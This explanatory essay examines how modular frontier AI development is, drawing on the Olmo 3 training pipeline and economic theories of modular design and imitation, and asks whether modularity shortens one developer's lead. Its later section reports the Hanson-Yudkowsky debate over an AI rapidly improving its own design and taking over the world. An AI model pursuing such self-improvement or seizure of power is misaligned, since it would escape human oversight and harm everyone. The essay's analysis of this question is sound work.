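# How modular frontier AI development is, and whether that limits one developer's lead

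## The parts of a frontier AI system and what it means for them to be modular

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write software and use tools. A small number of developers, meaning firms or laboratories that train their own large models, compete to build frontier models. The "stack" is everything a working product needs: a network design, data, a training method, thousands of specialised chips, software that keeps those chips working together, further training that makes the model useful, and a service that delivers its answers.

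If developers can improve each part of the stack while leaving the rest alone, rivals may be able to match a leader one part at a time, so that no developer stays ahead for long. If the parts work well only in combination, a leader may hold an advantage that rivals cannot copy one part at a time. Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on what "modular" means, and people use the word in several ways.

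### How developers make a frontier model

The leading commercial developers publish little about their training, so the clearest public view of the process comes from smaller, fully open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with their data, code and intermediate versions. The largest has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Olmo 3 is well below the frontier in size and ability, but it shows the order of the steps in building a model.

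The work starts with data. The Olmo team gathered web pages, academic PDFs and computer code, removed duplicates and filtered the web text for quality. This left about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. The team used experiments on small models to help set each topic's share of the mix. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens and converts them into the numbers on which the network trains.

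The architecture is the layout of that network. Olmo 3 is a transformer, like most current language models, and processes each token using the tokens before it. Before training began, the team limited this look-back to 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers, partly to make the finished model cheaper to run.

Developers also choose an optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of data, and hyperparameters, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). The architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters and training schedule make up the recipe, and they depend on one another. For example, the larger Olmo model used twice the peak learning rate of the smaller one, which the team calls unintuitive, but its batch size was also twice as large, which partly offset the higher rate.

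The training system takes the recipe and the token stream and spreads the calculation over many chips. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team used up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors for about 47 days. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, took most of that time. Next came a shorter stage on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and then one on long documents. The output is a base model, a saved set of parameters that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

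Post-training turns the base model into a product. The Olmo team trained its base model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results such as a correct solution to a math problem. This took about nine days. The team made two models from the same base, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly.

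Developers evaluate models throughout these stages, using test scores to choose which data mix or saved version to carry forward. Small test models often do no better than chance on mathematics and code, so the team had to build substitute measures.

Serving means running the finished model for users, where speed and cost per answer matter. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such tools and loops, along with other improvements made after pretraining, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Any extra training these improvements needed typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, so many more organisations can afford to work on the harness than can afford to pretrain a model.

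### Modules, interfaces and coupling

The vocabulary of modularity comes from engineering design. Ulrich's *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (1995) explains it with a cargo trailer, whose box protects the cargo and whose bed carries the weight. The interface between them consists of the contact surfaces, the bolt holes and the greatest force that the joint must bear. If the box bolts onto the bed, the manufacturer can thicken the bed for heavier loads and keep the same box, but if the box has a slot that grips the edge of the bed, a thicker bed needs a new box. Ulrich calls two components coupled when a change to one requires a change to the other for the product to work. He notes that almost any two connected parts are coupled under some extreme change, so in practice only useful changes matter.

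A module is a part that people can change without changing the others, as long as they keep to the agreed interface.

Parts of an AI system can run together even when they are poorly matched, whereas a trailer box either fits or doesn't. Almost any text in the right token format will run through a training system, but a poor match between the parts produces a weaker or more expensive model. Coupling in AI development is therefore a matter of degree. Two parts are more tightly coupled the more the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam makes training transformers more efficient, but most of the best models of an older design, the LSTM, used other optimisers. Adam's value depends on the model design, even though its software interface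 is the same for both. Similarly, the Olmo team had to run experiments to find the best post-training hyperparameters for each base model.

Modular development also differs from having modular parts inside the network. In a mixture of experts, many layers contain a set of small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models from Hugging Face, a company that builds open ones. The experts divide the calculation, but developers normally train them together with the router, and one team cannot simply take an expert away and improve it alone. If anything, the design adds coupling. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their small experiments because routing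 and balancing the load between experts are hard to reproduce at that size. Olmo 3 has no experts, but its makers still developed it in separable stages.

### Three questions under one word

A system can be modular for one purpose and not for another. In lecture notes for an MIT engineering course, Whitney (2011) asks whether people can deal with a system's subunits separately "to some degree", and poses the question for design, manufacturing, use and recycling. AI development raises three questions that should be kept separate.

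Experiments on models can show whether the parts interact weakly in their technical effects. A developer changes two parts separately, then both together, and compares the results.

*Can teams work on the parts in parallel?* This question is about organisation. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, say that modular design has three purposes, which are to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to allow for an uncertain future. They do not list easier imitation as a purpose. Their earlier book on the computer industry stresses that designers are free to experiment as long as they follow shared design rules. Formal models of modular design try to estimate the value of that freedom.

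Teams can work in parallel even on parts that interact, provided that someone does the work of fitting them together. Ettinger and colleagues describe this approach in the stage after pretraining. Researchers tested candidate datasets side by side in short runs, typically on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of ordinary web text. Promising datasets then went into full runs of 100 billion tokens, which showed how they performed in combination. The team held five major rounds of these integration tests and put the resulting models through some post-training to check that the gains survived. For the previous generation of the model, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists one group of contributors for the base model and another for the post-trained model, with at least one person in both.

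Whether another firm can take over one part without the rest depends on secrecy, licences and skill as well as on technology. Olmo 3's tokeniser derives from one that OpenAI made, which is one of the clearest cases of borrowing a single part. Data was harder to borrow. The Olmo team found that two outside datasets, one of rewritten mathematics and one of rewritten code, worked well, but the licences were too restrictive, so it rebuilt both by following the original methods. In short test runs the rebuilt mathematics data did at least as well as the original, although the team used more of it. The rebuilt code data raised the score on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, and exceeded 10.3 only in a longer run with more than twice as much data.

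The answers to these questions can differ. A data-filtering method might help every model that used it but never reach a rival because its owner keeps it secret. A firm can easily adopt tightly coupled parts if it takes them all together, because it doesn't need to know which parts depend on which. Hugging Face reports that the developer of Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and that Qwen's first models started from Meta's Llama. It recommends starting from proven architectures, hyperparameters and optimisers, because developers then benefit from years of other people's debugging.

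### Measuring an improvement in computation

Comparing a better optimiser with a better dataset requires a common unit. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same benefit without the improvement. Suppose a developer uses computation *C* for training and reaches performance *p*. With the improvement, the same computation gives a higher performance, *p\**. The gain is *C′/C*, where *C′* is the developer's estimate of the computation needed to reach *p\** without the improvement.

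In practice, researchers often have only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on certain tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. The gain was smaller on other tests, and a calculator doesn't help a model write an essay.

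The unit does not count the added expense of running a model. Having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate solutions brought a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. The unit also does not count savings in time or energy that leave the number of calculations unchanged. The gain from a technique can also vary with the size of the training run, and a single multiplier describes such a scale-dependent improvement at only one size.

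Compute-equivalent gain makes coupling measurable. Gundlach and colleagues set out the usual assumption with small numbers: if one improvement makes training 2 times as efficient and another makes it 3 times as efficient, the two together should give

2 × 3 = 6.

Suppose a developer applies both the 2× and the 3× improvement and measures a gain of 4× instead of 6×. The improvements interact, so a developer who already has the 3× improvement gets only 4/3, or about 1.3×, from adding the 2× one. A gain of 8× would also show interaction, with each improvement making the other more valuable. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gains were smaller than the product of the individual gains. Because improvements can interact, a rival that copies a 2× improvement into a different stack may get 1.3× from it, or nothing, or conceivably more than the inventor did.

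### The claim as a chain of steps

The claim that modularity keeps leads short has four steps:

1. The parts of the stack are weakly coupled.
2. Developers can therefore improve them in parallel.
3. Rivals can copy or match those improvements one at a time.
4. So no developer keeps a long lead.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. The parts may turn out to interact strongly, so that gains from separate teams do not add up as planned. Even if the parts interact weakly, work on them may not proceed in parallel, because experiments need the same chips. Hugging Face advises testing a promising change against the current design, adopting it if it works, and testing the next change against the new design, so changes are tested one after another. Parallel progress can also happen within every developer without anything passing between them, and it speeds up the leader as much as the followers.

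Even if rivals can copy its improvements, the leader may stay ahead by finding new ones as fast as rivals absorb the old ones. Improvements that work better at larger scale would have a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with large computing budgets gain more from new algorithms than developers with small ones, so two firms with the same technique may not benefit equally. In an informal newsletter post, the research institute Epoch AI makes the optimistic case for followers, which is that another laboratory catches up shortly after a breakthrough if many actors can easily replicate the innovation.

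Short leads are also weak evidence of modularity, unless other evidence rules out alternative explanations. Leads could be short in a tightly coupled field because rivals adopt whole published designs, or because several firms have the same idea in the same year.

### Two ways of stating a lead

A lead in months is the time between the leader reaching some level of capability and a rival reaching it. The rival's lag is the same gap. Outsiders usually have to estimate it from release dates, which can mislead if one developer holds finished models back longer than another.

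A lead in computation is the ratio of two developers' effective training compute on the same date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines effective training compute as the raw computation that would give the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. In the simplest case, it is the computation a developer actually uses multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain. A developer with twice the computation of its rival and methods three times as efficient is ahead by a factor of 6.

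Converting one measure into the other takes an assumption about the pace of progress. If the leader is ahead by a factor *F*, and the rival's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the rival needs

12 × log *F* / log *g* months

to reach the point where the leader stands today. The Epoch AI post offers a best guess of about 10 for yearly progress from better algorithms and data alone, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At 10, a rival whose computing budget stays fixed makes up a sixfold gap in about nine months. At 2 it needs about two and a half years, and at 50 between five and six months. The estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which also counts growing computing budgets, is more than 30 a year, or a little over six months for the same gap. A lead can therefore shrink in months while it stays constant in computation, simply because the whole field has sped up.

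## What theories of modular design predict about speed and imitation

Most of the theory of modularity comes from work on watches, computers, power plants and business strategies, and none of its models describes the training of a neural network. The models are still useful because they explain and roughly quantify two effects that people often conflate. Weak coupling between a technology's parts lets the technology improve faster and also makes it easier to copy.

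### Stable parts and weak links

The economist Herbert Simon made the basic argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he stops to answer a call, he loses only his work on the assembly he was putting together.

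Simon supposes a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 44 in a million by Simon's arithmetic. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt has a 90% chance of success. Hora loses about five parts' work per interruption, while Tempus loses about 100. Simon concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. He undercounts Hora's work, however, because a finished assembly takes ten parts, not five. Counting every part that each man adds brings the ratio nearer to 2,000.

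A saved base model works like one of Hora's subassemblies. If post-training goes wrong, the developer goes back to the saved parameters and loses days of work instead of weeks.

Research is mostly a search for something better, however, and Simon illustrates search with another example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would expect to test half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the expected number of trials falls to 10 × 50 = 500, because each dial gives separate feedback. AI developers get similar feedback when a small experiment shows that a new data filter or optimiser helps. That feedback can be weak, as it was for mathematics and code in the Olmo team's small test models.

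Few real systems have parts as independent as the dials of a safe. Simon calls the more usual case a nearly decomposable system, in which the links between subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good but imperfect walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out after several hours, but the whole building takes several days to reach almost the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

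The example suggests that whether a system is modular can depend on the period considered. A post-training team might treat the base model as fixed for a few months and need only a few summary facts about it. But over several generations of models, each team's choices will gradually change what works for the others.

### Choosing the best version of each part

*Design Rules* (2000), by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, identifies another gain from modularity. A developer doesn't know in advance whether a new design will beat the old one, but can keep the old one if it doesn't. The developer therefore has an option in the financial sense, the right but not the obligation to adopt the new design. Splitting a system into modules gives the developer a separate option on each module instead of one option on the whole system.

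Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, gives an example with four components of a computer. Redesigning a component is equally likely to add or remove $20 of value. Suppose two redesigns succeed and two fail. If the components are inseparable, the gains and losses cancel. If they are modules, the designer keeps the two good redesigns and gains $40. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the modular design gains $40, while the inseparable design gains only $15, even if its designer can reject the whole redesign when it turns out worse.

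With many modules, the gain follows a square-root rule. The rule depends on the assumptions that each module's value has a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that its variance is proportional to the number of design tasks in the module. It also depends on the assumptions that the modules' values are uncorrelated and that splitting the system leaves the distribution of its total value unchanged. *The Valuation of Modular Projects* (Rodrigues and Armada, 2005) lists and criticises these assumptions.

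Suppose too that a redesign is on average no better than the existing design, and let σ be the standard deviation of the whole system's value. The option to accept or reject one redesign of the whole is worth about 0.4σ. If the designer splits the system into *j* equal modules, each has a standard deviation of σ/√*j*, and the options together are worth

*j* × 0.4σ/√*j* = √*j* × 0.4σ.

Four modules therefore double the value of experimenting, and nine triple it.

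Running several experiments on each module raises the value further. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) use Q(*k*) for the expected best result of *k* parallel attempts. Under the assumptions above, the best of ten complete redesigns is worth about 1.5σ on average. If a module costs a quarter as much to redesign as the whole system, the same budget pays for ten attempts at each of four modules, and the best versions of the four are together worth about 3.1σ on average. A developer who could only redesign the whole system would need more than 500 attempts to expect the same gain.

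The assumptions are generous to modularity. Rodrigues and Armada point out that module values are correlated in practice, and that splitting brings no benefit when they are perfectly correlated and equally risky, unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable for some other reason. Gundlach and colleagues found that AI improvements can overlap in a similar way. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, also subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture, and treat the cost of experiments as one determinant of a module's value. A developer can afford far fewer experiments on a part it can test only in a full-size training run than on one it can test on a small model.

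Designs can also be too modular. In the simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, too much integration slowed adaptation and could lock a design into an inferior form. Too much modularity was worse, with designs cycling through changes without improving, as one would expect if each team kept adjusting to changes that other teams were about to reverse.

### How coupling slows improvement

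Baldwin and Clark's calculation covers a single round of redesign. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model what happens over many rounds. Their technology has *n* components, each with a cost, and changing any component also changes the costs of *d* − 1 others. An attempt at improvement goes as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
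2. Find the group of *d* components that it affects, including itself.
3. Draw new random costs for the whole group.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower, and otherwise keep the old ones.

After many attempts *t*, cost falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/(γ*d*)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. The reason lies in how good luck combines. As the components get cheaper, a random redraw is less likely to beat them, and when *d* components must change together, the draws have to be good enough in total. With γ = 1, every halving of cost makes the next success 2ᵈ times less likely for each attempt. The table gives the consequences for several values of *d*.

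| Components that change together (*d*), with γ = 1 | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

Records of real technologies often show a fall of about 20% per doubling, though researchers usually count units produced because they cannot count attempts. The exponent does not depend on the total number of components, so in the long run a system of 1,000 parts improves at the same rate as a system of ten, provided that a change in one part affects equally few others in both.

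Real components differ in how many others they affect. McNerney and colleagues account for this by finding, for each component, the smallest group of components whose redesign can improve it. The component with the largest such group determines the overall rate of improvement, and *d* in the formula becomes the size of that group. A single component with a large group can therefore slow progress in an otherwise modular design, and it also makes progress irregular. In a simulated seven-part system, one such component came to account for most of the cost, and total cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when a rare redesign succeeded.

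McNerney and colleagues checked the formula against simulations and proposed testing it on real technologies by comparing maps of their internal dependencies with their cost histories. Such a test would be difficult because γ is hard to measure separately. The model also assumes that the pattern of dependencies is fixed and that inventors guess at random, though McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that this family of models leaves out the exchange between science and technology. For AI, the general lesson about bottlenecks seems safer to rely on than any particular exponent.

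The model also implies that, without copying, weak coupling makes a head start in research more valuable, which goes against the claim that modularity keeps leads short. Suppose two developers work on the same design without learning from each other, and the leader has made twice as many attempts. The leader's cost is half its rival's if components change one at a time, but only 7% lower if ten must change together.

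To progress faster through parallel work, a developer also needs an organisation that can work in parallel. The "mirroring hypothesis" holds that an organisation's structure matches that of its product, so that separate teams build separate modules and a closely knit group builds an integrated product. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak examine the idea in software, including open-source software, and Colfer and Baldwin wrote about it more widely in 2016. The evidence across industries is inconclusive, so an outsider cannot safely infer how tightly coupled a product is from its maker's organisation chart. Drawing on the 2016 paper, Baldwin also warns that if designers split a system before they understand its dependencies, hidden ones can cause delays or make the whole system fail.

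### Copying a coupled system

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, used a model to test whether complexity alone could deter imitation, without the usual protections of secrecy, patents or resources that rivals lack. The model varies the number of elements in a firm's strategy and how much they interact. When there are many interactions, small mistakes greatly reduce the performance of a rival that tries to copy the whole strategy. Some successful strategies can therefore go unmatched even though anyone can study them, and a leader can keep its advantage after competitors have adopted many of the crucial elements.

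A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows the size of the effect. A product has eight parts, and a copier has a 0.9 chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all eight right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

If the parts do not interact and each supplies an eighth of the benefit, the copier can expect 90% of the benefit, because a wrong part loses only its own share. The copier can expect only 43% if the product is worthless unless every part is right. Most products fall between these extremes. For example, a product's parts may work in pairs, with each pair useful only if both parts are right.

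| Chance of copying each part correctly | Expected benefit if parts are independent | If parts work in four pairs | If all eight must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 43% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

Coupling protects the leader well when rivals know little about its methods, but hardly at all when they know nearly everything. A developer that publishes its full recipe, with code and parameters, moves its rivals towards the bottom row of the table.

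In the illustration, the copier gets only one attempt. If it could try again, with each attempt independent of the last, it would need only 2.3 attempts on average to get all eight parts right. That is a trivial obstacle if an attempt takes an afternoon, but a serious one if it takes a full training run. In practice, the copier may repeat its mistake because it still lacks the same knowledge. It does better if it can tell which part is wrong, because it can then fix the parts one at a time, as with Simon's clicking safe.

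Rivals don't always need an exact copy. *How Much to Copy?* (2010), another modelling study, distinguishes two uses of imitation. A firm can copy to match a high performer, or to break from its current practices and begin a new search. An imperfect copy may be good enough for the second use, since the firm goes on to adjust what it has copied. Developers that start from a published architecture and then change it, as Kimi K2's developer did with DeepSeek-V3's, may get some of both benefits.

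Tight coupling can also hurt the leader, which has to reproduce its own success in new settings. According to *Reproducing knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001), simple strategies are as easy for rivals to imitate as for their owners to replicate, and very complex ones are hard for both. The owner's advantage is greatest at moderate complexity, provided it has better information than its imitators. For an AI developer, replication probably means applying a recipe to the next, larger model. If the recipe's parts are so interdependent that nobody at the firm understands why the last model worked, the firm faces some of the same difficulty as its rivals.

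A firm can even use modularity to protect its knowledge. Baldwin and Henkel (2014) analyse an owner whose employees or partners might take valuable know-how elsewhere. The owner can trust them, license the know-how to them or pay them to stay loyal. Dividing the system into modules changes how well each option works, plausibly because someone who knows only one module has less to sell than someone who knows the whole system.

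Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy argued in a 2008 paper that modularity helps both innovators and imitators. If so, its net effect on a lead depends on how much it speeds up each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader with a modular stack improves its product by 10% a month and rivals copy each improvement after three months. The leader's product is then about 33% better than its rivals'. If the leader instead has an integrated stack, improves by 3% a month and is copied after a year, its product is about 43% better. In this example, modularity shortens the lead from twelve months to three but reduces the performance advantage only from 43% to 33%. If the modular leader improved slightly faster, its performance advantage would be larger than the integrated leader's.

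### Integrated firms and scarce parts

Clayton Christensen, a business scholar known for his theory of disruptive innovation, argued that integrated firms win while products are not yet good enough for their customers. A firm that controls both sides of an interface can tune the parts to each other and get performance that a standard interface would sacrifice. In his account, modular competitors do better once the product is good enough and customers care more about price, choice and convenience. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), which presents the simulations of excessive modularity, reports a similar rule from research on product design, that modular designs have the advantage when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance.

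Christensen's argument conflicts most with Baldwin and Clark's when a technology is young. Nobody knows yet which designs will work, so σ is large and the freedom to mix and match is worth a great deal. But designers also know least about how the parts depend on each other, and a fixed interface may reduce performance the most. In the four-module example, splitting adds 0.4σ to the value of one round of experiments, so the integrated design wins only if the interface reduces performance by more than that. Nobody has published such a figure for a frontier model. What counts as "good enough" also differs from one use to another. A model that summarises e-mails adequately may be useless for a month-long software project, so an integrated leader could lose its advantage in e-mail summaries while keeping it in long software projects.

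Even a fully modular industry can have powerful firms. Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, described how the computer industry changed from vertically integrated companies such as IBM, DEC and Wang, which made most of their own parts, to separate layers of firms making chips, computers, operating systems and applications. Baldwin dates the change to roughly 1985 to 1995. One attraction of modular standards, according to Gaynor and Bradner's *The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (2001), is that many people can experiment in parallel and users can pick the best modules. The integrated companies lost their dominance, but according to Baldwin, the largest computer firms in 2000 were those that sponsored or took part in the new open platforms.

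Baldwin's comparison of two kinds of system helps explain how a firm can keep its power. In a platform system, the add-ons are optional, but they are worthless without the platform. In a production process where every step is essential, the slowest step limits total output. If three steps can handle 100, 80 and 120 units a day, the process yields 80, and speeding up the first or third doesn't increase that. In either system, a firm controlling a part that everyone needs and few can supply can charge for it or keep it for its own products. Rivals may then be unable to catch up even if they copy every other part. In AI, the obvious candidate for the scarce part is computation.

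## The dispute over whether one AI project could pull far ahead

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI project could leave all the others behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with later exchanges. They disagreed about how likely it was that an obscure AI would start improving its own design and, within weeks or perhaps a couple of years, become powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson put the chance of such a sudden jump below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Much of their disagreement was about how easily improvements pass from one AI project to another, which also affects how long a commercial leader can stay ahead, though neither was writing about firms that sell language models.

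### Shared parts or deep insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood very early how computers could help people build better computer tools, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to speed up his own research, so the gains never compounded.

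Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices (he called this lumpy design), when competitors' resources differ widely, and when one win makes the next easier. They are smaller when information leaks and when competitors share standards that help them use leaked information. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added that results vary more when competitors' designs differ more. They therefore agreed on much of what determines the size of a lead, but disagreed about how lumpy AI progress is and how much AI designs would differ from one another.

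Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ greatly. He pointed out that the author of a chess program could get a database of past games but not a ready-made understanding of chess, so each new program did its own learning. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each store what they learn in their own internal form. Even if they run the same source code, they need a special language to exchange that knowledge, and different architectures make the exchange much harder. He expected the same barrier to stop AIs from trading improvements to their code, so each AI's improvements would compound only within that AI. He allowed some exceptions, such as AIs built by the same programmers on one architecture, or a major new algorithm worth selling.

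In the post "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts in a wide variety of forms and then converges. Steam cars and pneumatic mail once competed with the designs that now seem obvious. He thought commercial developers would try much harder than academic visionaries to match standards and share sources, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can build on each other's improvements. He admired Cyc, a project that was entering common-sense facts into a computer in a form that other systems might share.

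Hanson then restated the disagreement in terms of modularity. The "content" of a system is its small modular features, and its "architecture" is its most important and least modular features. If AIs improve mainly by adding content to a common architecture, the whole industry may grow quickly, but one project can hardly race ahead. A runaway project needs architecture to matter a great deal, and it needs to find many architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would multiply it by

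2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

Hanson guessed that a takeover required growth of more than twenty powers of ten, so he considered a factor of a million far too small. Yudkowsky thought that an AI past a critical point might need to grow by only two to six powers of ten to reach advanced nanotechnology, which would bring further gains. He also held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. His example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a compact mathematical way to represent causes and probabilities.

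### How lumpy progress is

When the two debated in person in 2011, Hanson illustrated why lumpiness matters. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty that it lacks, its overall advantage may be small. If only one insight matters, one team is more likely to have it while the others don't.

The statistics of averages support him. Suppose two teams each have an even chance of finding any given insight, independently of each other. If there are 100 insights of equal value, the number each team finds will typically differ by about seven. If there is only one insight, there is an even chance that one team will find it and the other will have nothing.

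They also disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson compared it to the quality of New York City, which comes from thousands of small things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a particular design and function. Hanson drew on research into innovation, which he read as showing that most value comes from many small improvements. He added that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

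Hanson (2019) returned to market concentration in *How lumpy AI services?*. The piece opens with the forecast by Marx, Engels and others that one main monopolist would come to dominate each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms. Most industries today still have several competitors. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he still thought AI unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning.

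### What each side would count as evidence

Hanson asked for evidence of a dense sequence of powerful architectural insights, either in AI research or in natural selection. He had looked at AI research and found endless variations on a few recycled ideas. He also argued that the gains from past transitions (the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry) had spread more evenly each time, because people had found better ways to share innovations.

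Yudkowsky's main historical evidence was human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have broadly similar anatomy, yet only humans build spacecraft. He took this as light evidence that a few final changes to a design can bring an enormous gain. Hanson instead credited culture, arguing that language let humans pass on what they learned and that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. One outcome that Yudkowsky accepted would count against him "to some degree" was researchers, rather than the AI itself, improving an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely but possible.

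The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano addressed the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so large and easy gains in that skill were still available. Developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so there should be fewer such gains left. He therefore expected that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy. Under his proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and neither doubling has happened yet.

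Christiano's test concerns the world economy, not the gap between developers, which can grow wide even when progress is smooth. If AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every six months, a developer with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Christiano's argument is a reason to think an obscure developer is less likely to jump ahead, but a much weaker reason to think a developer already in front won't become dominant.

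### Copying in pieces or hiring more teams

Hanson expected shared parts to hold leaders back, but modularity also gives the richest developer more ways to spend its money. In Clark and Baldwin's option model, a developer tries several redesigns and keeps the best. Suppose a rival can afford ten attempts to redesign a whole system and the leader can afford twenty. Under the model's assumptions, their best results will be worth about 1.54σ and 1.87σ on average, a gap of 0.33σ. If both split the system into four equal modules, each costing a quarter as much to redesign, both results double and the gap grows to 0.66σ, though the ratio between them stays the same.

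Copying works against this advantage. Suppose that improvements combine without interfering, and that each developer copies everything the other finds after a delay of *t* months. The leader's own teams multiply its performance by *a* each month, and the rival's teams multiply theirs by *b*. Both developers have everything older than *t* months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

(*a*/*b*)ᵗ.

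The table uses invented numbers. In each row the rival's own teams improve its performance by 5% a month.

| Leader's own improvement per month | Copying delay | Leader's performance relative to rival's | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 1.15 times | 1.0 months |
| 21% (twice as many teams) | 3 months | 1.53 times | 1.8 months |
| 10% | 6 months | 1.32 times | 1.9 months |

The rival's lag cannot exceed the copying delay, however many teams the leader hires, because after that delay the rival has everything the leader has today. Spending more can widen the performance gap, but to lead by more months, the leader needs something that rivals cannot copy as quickly.

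Copying therefore has the larger effect when rivals can copy quickly, when the copied parts work well in their stacks, and when the leader's extra teams mostly rediscover what its other teams have found. The largest developer benefits more if there are enough separate parts to keep its extra teams busy and enough chips for each team to test its ideas. Its discoveries must also stay secret for a while or be less valuable in other developers' stacks. Discoveries that lose value in another stack reflect a form of coupling, which tends to hinder the leader's own teams too. The leader would do best with a stack that is modular internally but hard for outsiders to take apart, for example because its interfaces are well documented for staff but kept secret.

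### Ideas that spread and computation that does not

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, gives a recent version of Hanson's view in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026). He doesn't think any company in 2026 will have technology that no other company can get, mainly because researchers keep moving between laboratories. He expects budgets and hardware to set companies apart, and sees no winner-takes-all outcome at present. Nathan Lambert, the other guest, began his answer by saying that laboratories put different energy into what they are trying to do.

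The copying model shows why hardware could matter more than ideas. If the leader in the first row of the table also had three times its rival's computation, its lead in effective compute would rise from 1.15 times to about 3.4 times. A rival whose computation stayed fixed would then need eight to nine months, instead of one month, to reach the leader's present level through better methods alone.

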